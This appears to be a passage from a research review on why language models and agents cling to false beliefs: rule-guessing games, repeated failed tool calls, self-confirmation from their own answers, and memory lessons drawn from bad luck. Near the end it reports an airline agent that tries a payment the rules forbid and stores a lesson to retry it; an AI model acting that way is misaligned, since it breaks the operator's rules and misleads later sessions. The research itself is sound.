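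Between 12 and 42 per cent of the models' tests contradicted their current guess. Success rates ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Pro. GPT-4o found the rule in nine games, each time with its first guess, before running any tests. In each of the other 71 games, it ran 45 tests and never moved from a wrong guess to the right one. Gemini-2.5-Pro found the rule after about 70 per cent of its wrong first guesses, taking nearly thirteen tests on average.

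The models can't have persisted in order to keep earning points, because they had to make a test on every turn and neither answer earned any. They might still have treated "yes" as a kind of success, much as positive payoffs seemed to discourage exploration in Austin and colleagues' experiments.

The set-ups that more often tested triples that didn't fit their own guesses also solved more games, but this correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that such tests help. Reasoning raised the success rate of all three Qwen3 models, yet it cut their share of such tests by half or more. GPT-4o made about nine of them per game without once correcting itself. Some may have got the "no" that the guess predicted, and others may have refuted the guess without suggesting the right rule. The measure also leaves out Klayman and Ha's point that a triple that fits the guess can refute it too, which can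 happen here because some of the hidden rules, such as "all prime numbers", are narrow.

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) criticize the study for this in *FALSIFYBENCH*, which uses a word game where the first guess is usually too narrow. For example, the player sees a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and has to find the hidden category "animal". A player who guesses "vertebrate" and keeps naming vertebrates learns nothing, whereas naming three insects would show that the category is wider. The player has 20 turns and, unlike in the number game, hears whether each final answer is correct.

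Twelve models played 100 games each, and the best, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the hidden category in 75 per cent of its games. Only 27 per cent of its tests were positive, meaning that it expected the example to fit. For models without extended reasoning, that share was between 66 and 82 per cent, and none of them succeeded in more than 41 per cent of games. After allowing for other differences between the models, Bertolazzi and colleagues estimate that the odds of success were about sixty times lower in a game with only positive tests than in one with none. The study is correlational, but positive tests should be expected to fail here because at most turns the model's guess was narrower than the hidden category.

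### What helped

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In *Think-in-Opposites*, the player is told to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. In *Dual-Goal*, the player looks for two rules, one for DAX triples, which fit the hidden rule, and one for MED triples, which don't. The feedback on each triple is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no".

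Klayman and Ha explain why the second remedy works in people. In an earlier experiment, players who had to find two rules, one for DAX and one for MED, made even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better. They still tested each rule with examples they expected to fit it, but these tests could now refute their guess about the other rule. If an example they expected to be MED turned out to be DAX, their guess about DAX was wrong.

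The remedies' average success rates for language models were:

| Set-ups | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's main improvement, from 42 to 56 per cent, applies only to models that reason. Without reasoning, neither remedy significantly changed how often models contradicted their guesses, and Dual-Goal made them less successful at guessing the rule.

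The remedies also helped with other kinds of rules. When the hidden rule concerned signs, such as "all negative", Dual-Goal raised the reasoning models' average success rate from 14 to 72 per cent, while Think-in-Opposites raised it only to 26 per cent. For rules about odd and even numbers, Think-in-Opposites did better. Each model played only 15 games of each kind, so these figures are rough.

More contradicting tests can't fully explain the gains. Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate of QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, from 50 to 59 per cent, while its share of contradicting tests hardly changed. A further experiment suggests that models also have trouble thinking of the right rule. The researchers gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning, a list of twelve rules that fit the first triple and told them that all were equally likely. With only four tests and five guesses, the models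 found the rule in 69 to 79 per cent of games. Five blind guesses from such a list would succeed 42 per cent of the time, so the improvement is partly due to the task being easier. But when the models could see the list, Think-in-Opposites added at most nine percentage points, and for one model it added nothing. A list of untried options also got models to explore in Karim and Keon's simulated laboratory.

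Training can make the remedy last without a special prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the tests that the larger Qwen3-32B chose under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and its success rate rose from 21 to 59 per cent. When they trained Qwen3-32B on the tests it had chosen itself under that prompt, its rate rose from 41 to 64 per cent. Its success also rose from 57 to 77 per cent on a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. Using the prompt directly in that task gave 86 per cent. The smaller model's gains there were too small to distinguish from chance.

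### Predictions that change while decisions don't

In the number game, a model may keep a false guess because it never sees an answer that contradicts it. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the model has already been given contradictory evidence. The models in this study didn't choose what to observe, so poor testing can't explain any failure to drop a false guess.

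A hidden machine gives each of sixteen positions one of two labels. The model reads a log of observed labels, about 8 per cent of which are misreported. A default predictor assumes a single boundary, with one label at every position below it and the other at every position from there up. In a quarter of the games this is wrong, because one label fills a block of positions and the other appears on both sides. The model then chooses one of four actions. It can keep the default predictor, patch it by treating one position as an exception, wait for one more label, or *expand*, which means giving up points for a fuller predictor that covers every kind of pattern the game can produce. The model is scored on how well the chosen predictor forecasts later labels, minus any points it gave up.

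The game is small enough for the researchers to calculate the best choice, and expanding isn't always best once the old assumption looks false. In one log, every label fits a boundary at position 4 except for two contrary labels at position 15, and the probability of a block is 71 per cent. If position 16 will be revealed next, the best choice is to expand when the price is low, wait when it is moderate and patch when it is high. So it can be reasonable to keep a simple view that is probably wrong when replacing it costs more than the better forecasts are worth.

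The main test used thirteen open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning. To compare the models' predictions with their decisions, Li and colleagues changed only the last line of the prompt, which asked either for a decision or for the label the model expected at a position not yet seen. In cases where expanding was the best choice, the models' predictions had moved towards those of the block pattern 53 to 65 per cent of the time. Yet ten of the models almost never chose to expand. The other three expanded in about half of these cases, but no more often when their predictions had moved.

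The models' predictions changed on both sides of the block's edge and well inside the block, as if the contrary labels came from a boundary that had moved. A learner that had understood the block would change its predictions sharply at the edge and leave them alone well inside it, so it would be too strong to say that the models had learned the right pattern and ignored it. They had detected that something was wrong without working out what, and this affected their predictions but not their decisions.

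Pointing out the failures in the prompt made almost no difference. Describing all the possible patterns changed decisions, but did not make them depend on the evidence. It raised Qwen 3 8B's average probability of expanding from 1.5 to 71 per cent in games where a single boundary was correct, and the probability was no higher when the results in the log supported a block. The task is learnable, since small networks trained from scratch on the game, using only the score, came close to the best possible choices.

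The researchers then told the models how much expanding would gain per round. All thirteen became more likely to expand as the stated gain rose, but eleven ignored both the price and the number of rounds left. The other two expanded nearly every time.

Three models were also allowed to reason at length. When the gain was stated, all three weighed it against the price and the remaining rounds in roughly the right proportions. When it was not, only Qwen 3 8B finished reasoning within the limit, typically after about 14,000 tokens (word fragments). Its probability of expanding was 8 per cent when the log came from a block and 4 per cent for matching logs from a single boundary, although expanding was the best choice in 53 per cent of the block cases. It mostly reasoned its way to patching the old assumption or waiting for another label. The words "interval" and "block" appeared in fewer than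 1 per cent of its reasoning texts, so it seems hardly ever to have considered the pattern that would have explained the failures.

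## Agents whose earlier actions stay in the transcript

An agent's transcript contains its past actions and their results. A phrase that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so a model trained to continue text may repeat an action simply because it is already in the transcript, regardless of its result or whether the model predicts that it will work.

Failed tool calls are the clearest example of this. A tool call is a line of text, such as find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann'), that the surrounding software carries out. If the call fails, the software usually adds the call and the error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), practitioners argue that a model will stop repeating the action if it sees the failure.

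### Repeating a call that has just failed

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this assumption on six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and SmolLM2 families, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The largest is about a quarter the size of the smallest models in the label-machine study.

Most of the tests took place in a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan took calls that would work and broke each one in a typical way, for instance by leaving out an argument or writing a date as "September 19, 2026" where the tool expected 2026-09-19. The measure is the *corrective gain*:

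G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

Here a is the broken call, o is its error message, C is the transcript before the attempt, and π is the probability that the model writes a next. A positive gain means the record of the failure makes the model less likely to write the same call again.

The unit is the *nat*, which measures differences between natural logarithms. If two probabilities differ by 1 nat, one is e (about 2.72) times the other. A difference of 2 nats is a factor of about 7.4.

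The average gain was −17.38 nats, so the record of the failure made the failed call about 35 million times more likely. The factor is large because a call has many tokens, and any exact string of that length has a very low probability to begin with. Per token, the gain was about −1.03 nats, a factor of 2.8. Gumaan also tested three of the models on short Python programs with a deliberate mistake, using real interpreter output, and again found a gain of about −1 nat per token.

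The failed call became more likely in every model after the failure. Among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), its share of the probability rose from 6 to 54 per cent. At a temperature of 0, the models would have written the failed call token for token on an average of 19 per cent of the items, up from 0 per cent before the failure. This rate varied widely between families. It was 43, 41 and 27 per cent for the three SmolLM2 models, 3 per cent for the Qwen2.5 model, and 0 per cent for the Qwen3 and Llama models.

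### The call's wording and the error message

The failed call and the error message enter the transcript together. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the software had recorded the call. The call's presence alone raised the log-probability of repeating it by about 14.5 nats, or 83 per cent of the total effect. Restoring the error message added nearly 3 nats, perhaps because the message names the tool and the argument again. In the programming task, the interpreter's message did lower one model's log-probability of repeating the failed program, but only by 0.67 nats, while the program's presence raised it by 71 nats.

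Rewriting the error message had no measurable effect on the probability that the model would repeat a failed call, even when the new message named the argument it should have used. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls didn't change the probability either. Extra copies of the call made repetition more likely, by 0.7 nats if the error message quoted the call and by 3.3 nats if the same call had already failed twice. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect, and a note saying only that attempt 1 had failed worked about as well.

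Gumaan concludes that the problem lies in how the software writes the transcript, not in how well the models understand errors. The evidence for the first claim is strong, since removing the call's wording helped and rewording the error message didn't. The second claim is less certain, because a model that hardly changes its behaviour after an error message may have understood the message but copied its earlier call anyway, or may never have understood it.

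### When the mistakes are the model's own

Gumaan wrote the broken calls in these tests, and the models had been unlikely to produce them. In a further experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B worked by itself at temperature 0 through 24 office tasks of up to six steps each. Versions of the experiment differed in what the software did after a failed call.

| After a failed call, the software | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
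|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keeps both and tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Keeps both and blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Keeps only a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps only a description and blocks exact repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed step caused by far the most repetition. It restores the exact text that led to the failed call, and at temperature 0 the same text always produces the same call.

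This result also limits the paper's main finding. When the failed call was the model's own first choice, the model repeated it far less often if the transcript showed the failure. Keeping the failed call in the transcript can therefore be better than erasing it, even though seeing the call's wording makes the model more likely to repeat it.

Fewer repeats did not mean more solved tasks. In one run, the model tried to save a file with the same faulty call five times. When the software blocked exact repeats, the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat calls raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14 of 24. Gumaan has no explanation for this increase, and the drop in repeats was too small to distinguish from chance.

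### Starting again without the failed attempt

Gumaan's *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models a task as T tool calls that must all succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context, or a higher probability ε₁ if the context contains a failed attempt. The chance of completing the task is therefore (1 − ε₀)^T in the first case and (1 − ε₁)^T in the second. Gumaan fitted the model to results on a software repair benchmark and reports that ε₁ is about 7.1 times ε₀. With 20 calls and an ε₀ of 1 per cent, that would reduce the chance of success from 82 to 23 per cent. Some of the gap may come from the tasks rather than the context, because a task that an agent has already failed is probably harder than average.

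Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, avoided this problem by giving the same model the same failed programming tasks with and without its earlier attempt in the prompt. The model could retry up to eight times at a temperature of 0.8, so it could write a different program even from a clean prompt. A Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters eventually solved 74.9 per cent of 378 tasks with the clean prompt. It solved 68.8 per cent when the prompt contained its failed program, whether or not the test results were included.

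When three sizes of Qwen could see their previous program, 33 to 68 per cent of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when they couldn't. Adding solved examples from other tasks did no harm, so the longer prompt was not the cause. At 7 billion parameters, the models still made nearly identical retries, but seeing the previous program now made almost no difference to their success. Verma suggests that this is because a stronger model's first attempt is usually a better program to start from.

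Verma's success with clean prompts is compatible with Gumaan's failure. A clean restart helps if random sampling can produce something new, which it can't at a temperature of 0.

### Repetition in larger models

Within each family that Gumaan tested at more than one size, the larger model showed a smaller effect. A line fitted to all six models would put the effect at zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate, which ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out.

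Studies of larger agents have counted loops instead of measuring corrective gain. *TIDE* (2026) reports a loop rate of 32 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through holes. Larger models in the same family looped less, and DeepSeek and Gemini models hardly looped in any of five environments. *SciAgentGym* (2026), which analysed 6,617 errors by agents using scientific tools, also found that weaker models kept making similar calls, while the best models stopped repeating themselves.

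Exact repetition of failed calls therefore looks mostly like a small-model problem. But an error message usually makes it clear that a call failed. In the planet games, where a loss could be bad luck, large models were much slower to abandon a losing choice.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes another way, besides copying, that an agent's past actions can mislead it. This problem would affect even a perfect predictor of text.

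Suppose that one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that in these records, opening either box is always followed by a prize.

Then the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it treats its own choice as another line in the expert's records, it assigns probability 1 to having picked the right box, when the real chance is one half. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives an example with text, in which a model with no information about who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell" and then treats the guess as a statement that Maxwell is the author.

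The mistake is to treat an action as an *observation* when it was an *intervention*. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, so it was evidence about the location. The model's choice didn't depend on the location, so it was no evidence at all. If θ is the unknown state of the world, a is the action and o is its result, the two ways of updating are:

Observation: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

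Intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The term P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would take action a if the world were in state θ. An agent that chose the action without knowing θ has to leave this term out.

A variation on the boxes shows how the extra term can make a false belief persist despite bad results. One of two slot machines pays 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The expert knows which is better and picks it nine times out of ten. A model imitating the expert happens to start with machine 1 and gets nothing.

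The expert would pick machine 1 with probability 0.9 if it were better and 0.1 if it were worse. A model that counts its own choice as an observation therefore multiplies the odds in favour of machine 1 by nine. Machine 1's failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Together, the choice and the failure make the odds 6 to 1 in favour of machine 1.

| | Own choice treated as an observation | Own choice treated as an intervention |
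|---|---|---|
| Odds that machine 1 is better, after choosing it | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds after it fails once | 6 to 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Chance that the model picks it again | 79% | 42% |
| Odds after picking it five times and failing each time | 7,776 to 1 | About 1 to 8 |

The model that mistakenly counts its own choices as evidence becomes more confident in machine 1 with every loss, because each choice of machine 1 raises its confidence more than the loss that follows lowers it. This happens even though the model has all the evidence it needs and weighs the losses correctly. The model that treats its choices as interventions is doing Thompson sampling, as Ortega and colleagues point out, and would soon try the other machine.

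The mistake does no harm if the model can see everything that the expert's choice depended on. For example, a model that knows where the prize is can't learn anything more about its location from its own choice of box. Training can also teach a model to distinguish its own actions from the expert's. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) prove in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that learners trained on the consequences of their own choices learn to recover from early mistakes, while those trained only on records of the expert treat their own bad actions as the expert's. Developers now train many language models on the models' own attempts at tasks as well as on human text, so we can't tell from this argument how often current models make the mistake.

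### How a model's own answer affects its confidence

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) tests whether models become more confident just from seeing their own answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. They asked each question again and either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". Some versions of the second prompt also contained advice presented as coming from another language model, whose accuracy was stated.

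The model changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When it saw its answer and got no advice, it never changed the answer. Seeing the answer raised its confidence in that answer by an average of 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, so the measure doesn't depend on how the model describes its certainty.

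Simple copying doesn't fully explain the effect. In an easy task about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's correct answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5 per cent of the time. The model changed its original answers only 8.8 per cent of the time, so its responses still depended on the question.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. This doesn't fit Ortega and colleagues' account very well, because another model's answer is real evidence and should raise confidence at least as much as the model's own. Kumaran and colleagues instead propose that the model tends to stay consistent with its own earlier choices, a tendency psychologists have also found in people.

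When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far, on average, as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time recommends a. By Bayes' rule, the odds for b fall from 4:1 to 12:7, so the model should still be 63 per cent confident in b. A shift 2.58 times as large would bring its confidence in b down to 37 per cent, and it would switch answers.

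The two errors partly cancelled out. After contrary advice, the model's confidence in its first answer averaged 30 percentage points too low when the answer was hidden and about 9 points too high when it was visible. GPT-4o also stuck to visible answers and gave contrary advice too much weight. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, stuck to visible answers too, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence.

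Advice, unlike a loss in the planet games, states outright that the other answer is right, which may explain why models overreact to advice but learn little from losses. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too ready to defer to whoever disagrees with them. A model might therefore give up a false belief when a person objects to it, yet keep it after many bad results of its own.

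### Whether earlier errors cause more errors

An agent's transcript can also contain mistakes that nobody pointed out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether these lead to further mistakes. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. They replaced some of each model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

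The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. This was true even of very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. Asking models to check their answers helped only partly, but removing the earlier turns reduced the problem.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the preceding text. Their reasoning also started afresh each turn and didn't refer to earlier answers.

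Reasoning models do less well when the error is a failed attempt at the problem they are working on. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models mathematics, science and code problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of hard competition problems from 2024, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52 to 17.5 per cent. The strongest models lost much less. Across four sets of competition problems, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro at most about 4.

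Most of these wrong solutions came from other models, so a preference for one's own answers can't explain the drop. Models seem to pick up a method from a wrong solution, as well as an answer. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' attempts were closer in structure to the wrong solution when they had seen it than when they hadn't. Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. When they had correctly judged the solution to be wrong themselves, Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly.

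GPT-OSS-20B also gradually became less accurate as it repeatedly read its previous solution and tried to improve it. When the researchers instead took the most common answer from several independent attempts, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found a mistake in the solution it had read. Its accuracy on the 2024 competition problems rose from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent, still below the 52 per cent it achieved with no solution in the prompt. On three other sets of competition problems, accuracy rose by only 2 to 7 points. The training also made the model worse at using correct solutions.

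## Lessons an agent writes into its memory

An agent that starts a new session no longer has the transcript of the last one, so a failed attempt recorded there can't mislead it, but it can't learn from the attempt either. Developers therefore often have agents write *lessons*, short pieces of advice drawn from one session for use in later ones. If a lesson is wrong, the agent starts the next session with a false belief, usually without the results that led to it.

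### How a run becomes a lesson

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that later studies have used as a starting point. Before each task, the software adds the lessons from the most similar earlier task to the agent's instructions. After the task, the same language model judges whether the run succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The software adds these to the memory and never removes any.

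The model's verdict determines which of two instructions it gets for writing the lessons. After a success, it has to analyse why the run worked and summarize strategies that would work elsewhere. After a failure, it has to reflect on why the run failed and write down how to prevent that. The failure instruction is worded as if every failure were preventable. A model that made a good decision and then ran into a brief server fault gets the same instruction as one that made a blunder.

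Even so, the lessons help on average. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7 to 46.3 per cent. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent.

The model's verdicts on the shopping tasks were right only 72.7 per cent of the time, so more than a quarter of the runs led to the wrong instruction. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were right 70 to 90 per cent of the time and found that the agent did about equally well with all of them. This suggests that the agent can tolerate some mistakes about whether a run succeeded. It doesn't show how the agent does when the verdict is correct but the outcome was due to luck, because even a perfect judge would count a good decision with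 an unlucky result as a failure.

### What a rule leaves out

Suppose a log records one failure in 200 runs for tool X and 60 failures in 200 runs for tool Y. With the uniform prior from the earlier bandit example, the estimated success rates are 99 per cent for X and 70 per cent for Y. X would have to fail 85 more times in a row for its estimate to fall below Y's.

Suppose the agent writes "X is unreliable, use Y" after X's one failure, and in a later session it has this rule but not the log. If it assumes the rule comes from a single failed trial, its estimate for X is 1/3, well below its estimate for Y. The agent then switches from X to Y because of one result that should have moved its estimate by less than a percentage point.

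An agent can also drop a rule's conditions when it records the rule. "If X times out, try Y in the same run" is sensible advice, but the agent can easily shorten it to "use Y", which is bad advice for the first attempt. If the agent writes three lessons from one failure, a later reader may mistake them for three separate pieces of evidence.

A lesson doesn't have to lose all this. A model can write the counts and the conditions into it, and some models do.

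### Lessons written after bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether a lesson an agent draws from a chance result can change its next decision. Each of the study's 256 invented scenarios, or worlds, was a routine job, such as exporting sales records, that two tools could do at the same cost. A log gave the results of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 per cent. The gap was always too wide for one more result to change which tool had the better record.

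In a scripted earlier run, an agent read the log and used either the better tool or the worse one. Nakayashiki assigned the outcome, either a success or a temporary error such as "upstream temporarily unavailable". A language model then wrote a lesson from this run using ReasoningBank's instructions, adapted slightly so that the lesson could name the tools.

Next, a fresh session of the same model had to name the tool it would call first in a new run of the job. It received the full log, the result of the earlier run and one memory item. The item was the lesson, a lesson written from the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact about the job, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the main run began.

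After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time if they had read the lesson from that failure. The rate was 0.4 per cent both with the irrelevant fact and with a lesson written from a success. The models could see the log in every case, so a lost record can't explain the difference.

The lesson had this effect only when it came with news of the failure. When the same lesson followed a report that the better tool had just succeeded, the models chose the worse tool 0.2 per cent of the time. No version of the test included a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect could come from reading about the failure twice.

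Nakayashiki's main measure takes how much more often the models chose the worse tool after a failure than after a success, and subtracts the same difference for models that read the irrelevant fact:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

This figure depended heavily on what the log contained. In the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures are independent one-off events and that the next run has always started normally, the effect was 4.2 points. In the other half, it was 18.1 points.

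If the log contains that statement, choosing the worse tool is clearly a mistake. Without it, the better tool might still be down after a recent failure, so some caution is defensible. But the models that read the irrelevant fact also knew about the failure, and they almost never switched. They judged that one failure wasn't enough reason to switch, and the lesson added no evidence.

### Good luck and bad luck

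Lessons from lucky successes had almost no effect. When the worse tool had happened to work, the models chose it 0.4 per cent of the time with the lesson from that success in memory and 0.3 per cent of the time with the irrelevant fact there instead. The effect on Nakayashiki's measure was 0.2 points (95 per cent interval −0.1 to 0.5). DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to an exception, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none without it.

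ReasoningBank's two instructions may explain the difference. The model has to look for something to do differently after a failure, but after a success it has to praise a choice despite clear evidence against it in the log. Nakayashiki didn't test this explanation. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent that chose the better tool cited the tool's reliability, while the agent that chose the worse one gave no reason.

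Two changes to the writing instruction reduced the effect of bad luck. The first was a three-sentence note that told the models to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, not to treat one outcome as evidence by itself, and to recommend changing course only if the decision had been unsound. With this note, the models chose the worse tool 7.5 per cent of the time after a chance failure.

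The other change replaced the two instructions with a single one for both successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. This reduced the figure to 3.1 per cent. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Ordinary lesson | Lesson written with the added note | Lesson written under the single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
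|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
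| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Neither change made much difference to Mistral Large 4, and the added note did little for Qwen 3.8 Max or Kimi K3. The single instruction changed two things at once, so we can't tell whether the shared wording or the option of changing nothing had more effect. Either change might also make a model slow to react when a tool really has broken, which the study couldn't test because every failure in it was meaningless.

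Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so the differences between models could come from the writing, the reading or both. One lesson by Qwen 3.8 Max recommended trying the other backup tool in the same run if the first one failed. The advice was reasonable, but the next session used it to decide which tool to try first, and picked one that had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs over one that had succeeded in 309. Claude Opus 5.5 kept both tools' success rates in one of its lessons and added that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". The session that read this lesson stayed with the better tool.

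Obedience doesn't explain the effect in every model. Kimi K3 never followed the bare order to use the worse tool in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 followed it four times, yet both sometimes switched to that tool because of a lesson. A developer who tests an agent's memory only by adding bad orders to it could miss this problem.

Nakayashiki measured a single step, in which a model read one lesson and named a tool without running it. If the two tools' success rates differ by 25 percentage points, 11 extra wrong choices per hundred mean about three fewer successes. Lessons didn't accumulate in the study, so it doesn't show whether such losses grow. The worse tool fails often, and its failures might soon produce lessons that send the agent back to the better one. But an agent that has stopped using the better tool gets no new results from it, which is how underestimates persist in the hot stove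 effect.

### Lessons that endorse a mistake

The harmful lessons in Nakayashiki's study came from sound decisions that had failed by chance. A lesson can also defend an unsound decision. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, call this the *self-confirmation trap*. The agent does something that the task's rules or feedback show to be wrong, then stores a lesson that recommends or justifies doing it. An accurate record of a failure doesn't count, and neither does an error that first appears when the agent writes the lesson.

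One example is an airline agent that tries to charge a reservation change to a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order. It stores advice to reorder them and try again, still with the forbidden payment. If the agent follows this advice in a later session and fails, it can blame the order again. The new failure fits both the true explanation and the false one, so it may not lead the agent to correct the lesson.

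Zhu and colleagues' method, *Execute-Distill-Verify*, brings in other models before anything enters the memory:

1. Execute: two different language models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. Distill: a third model compares the four runs with the task's rules and feedback, picks the best run and proposes one to three lessons.
3. Verify: the two models that did the task vote separately on each lesson. The software stores it only if both approve.

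They tested the method mainly on τ²-bench, where an agent serves airline, retail and telecom customers under a set of company rules. One model, MiniMax-M2.1, did the final tasks with each set of lessons. For the last column of the table, three people looked for the trap only in lessons from retail tasks with at least one failed run. They didn't know which method had produced each lesson.

| Source of the lessons | Success on tasks the lessons came from | Success on new tasks | Lessons that endorse a mistake |
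|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 76.4% | 76.4% | – |
| The agent reflects on its own single run | 77.7% | 76.5% | 22% |
| ReasoningBank, one run per task | 79.0% | 77.9% | 16% |
| ReasoningBank, four runs compared | 82.3% | 81.1% | 11% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | 86.6% | 85.1% | 5% |

An agent that reflected on only one of its own runs barely improved on new tasks. Comparing several runs helped much more, probably because a mistake is easier to spot next to an attempt that avoided it. The vote added less, raising the success rate on the retail tasks from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent.

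The vote was still a good filter. The two voters blocked 88 per cent of the wrong lessons but also 18 per cent of the correct ones. This raised the share of correct lessons from 80 per cent of those proposed to 96.5 per cent of those that passed.

To test whether bad lessons cause mistakes, Zhu and colleagues selected new retail tasks in which the agent had retrieved a lesson that endorsed an error. They ran the tasks 60 times with the lesson, 60 times without it and 60 times with a corrected version. The agent repeated the error in 50 per cent of the runs with the original lesson, 30 per cent of those without it and 20 per cent of those with the corrected version. The stored lesson therefore strengthened a tendency that the model already had. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many different tasks the 60 runs covered, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

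The voters only study past runs and never test the advice. Because they also did the task, they may approve a lesson that repeats their own misunderstanding, which different models can share. The voting prompt also uses one field for both the official rules and lessons from earlier tasks, so a false lesson already in the memory could influence which new ones the voters accept.

### A false item in the goal notes

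Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed a note for hours while playing Pokémon Blue through software written by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. The software kept a list of goals and a summary of progress, which the model read before choosing its next moves.

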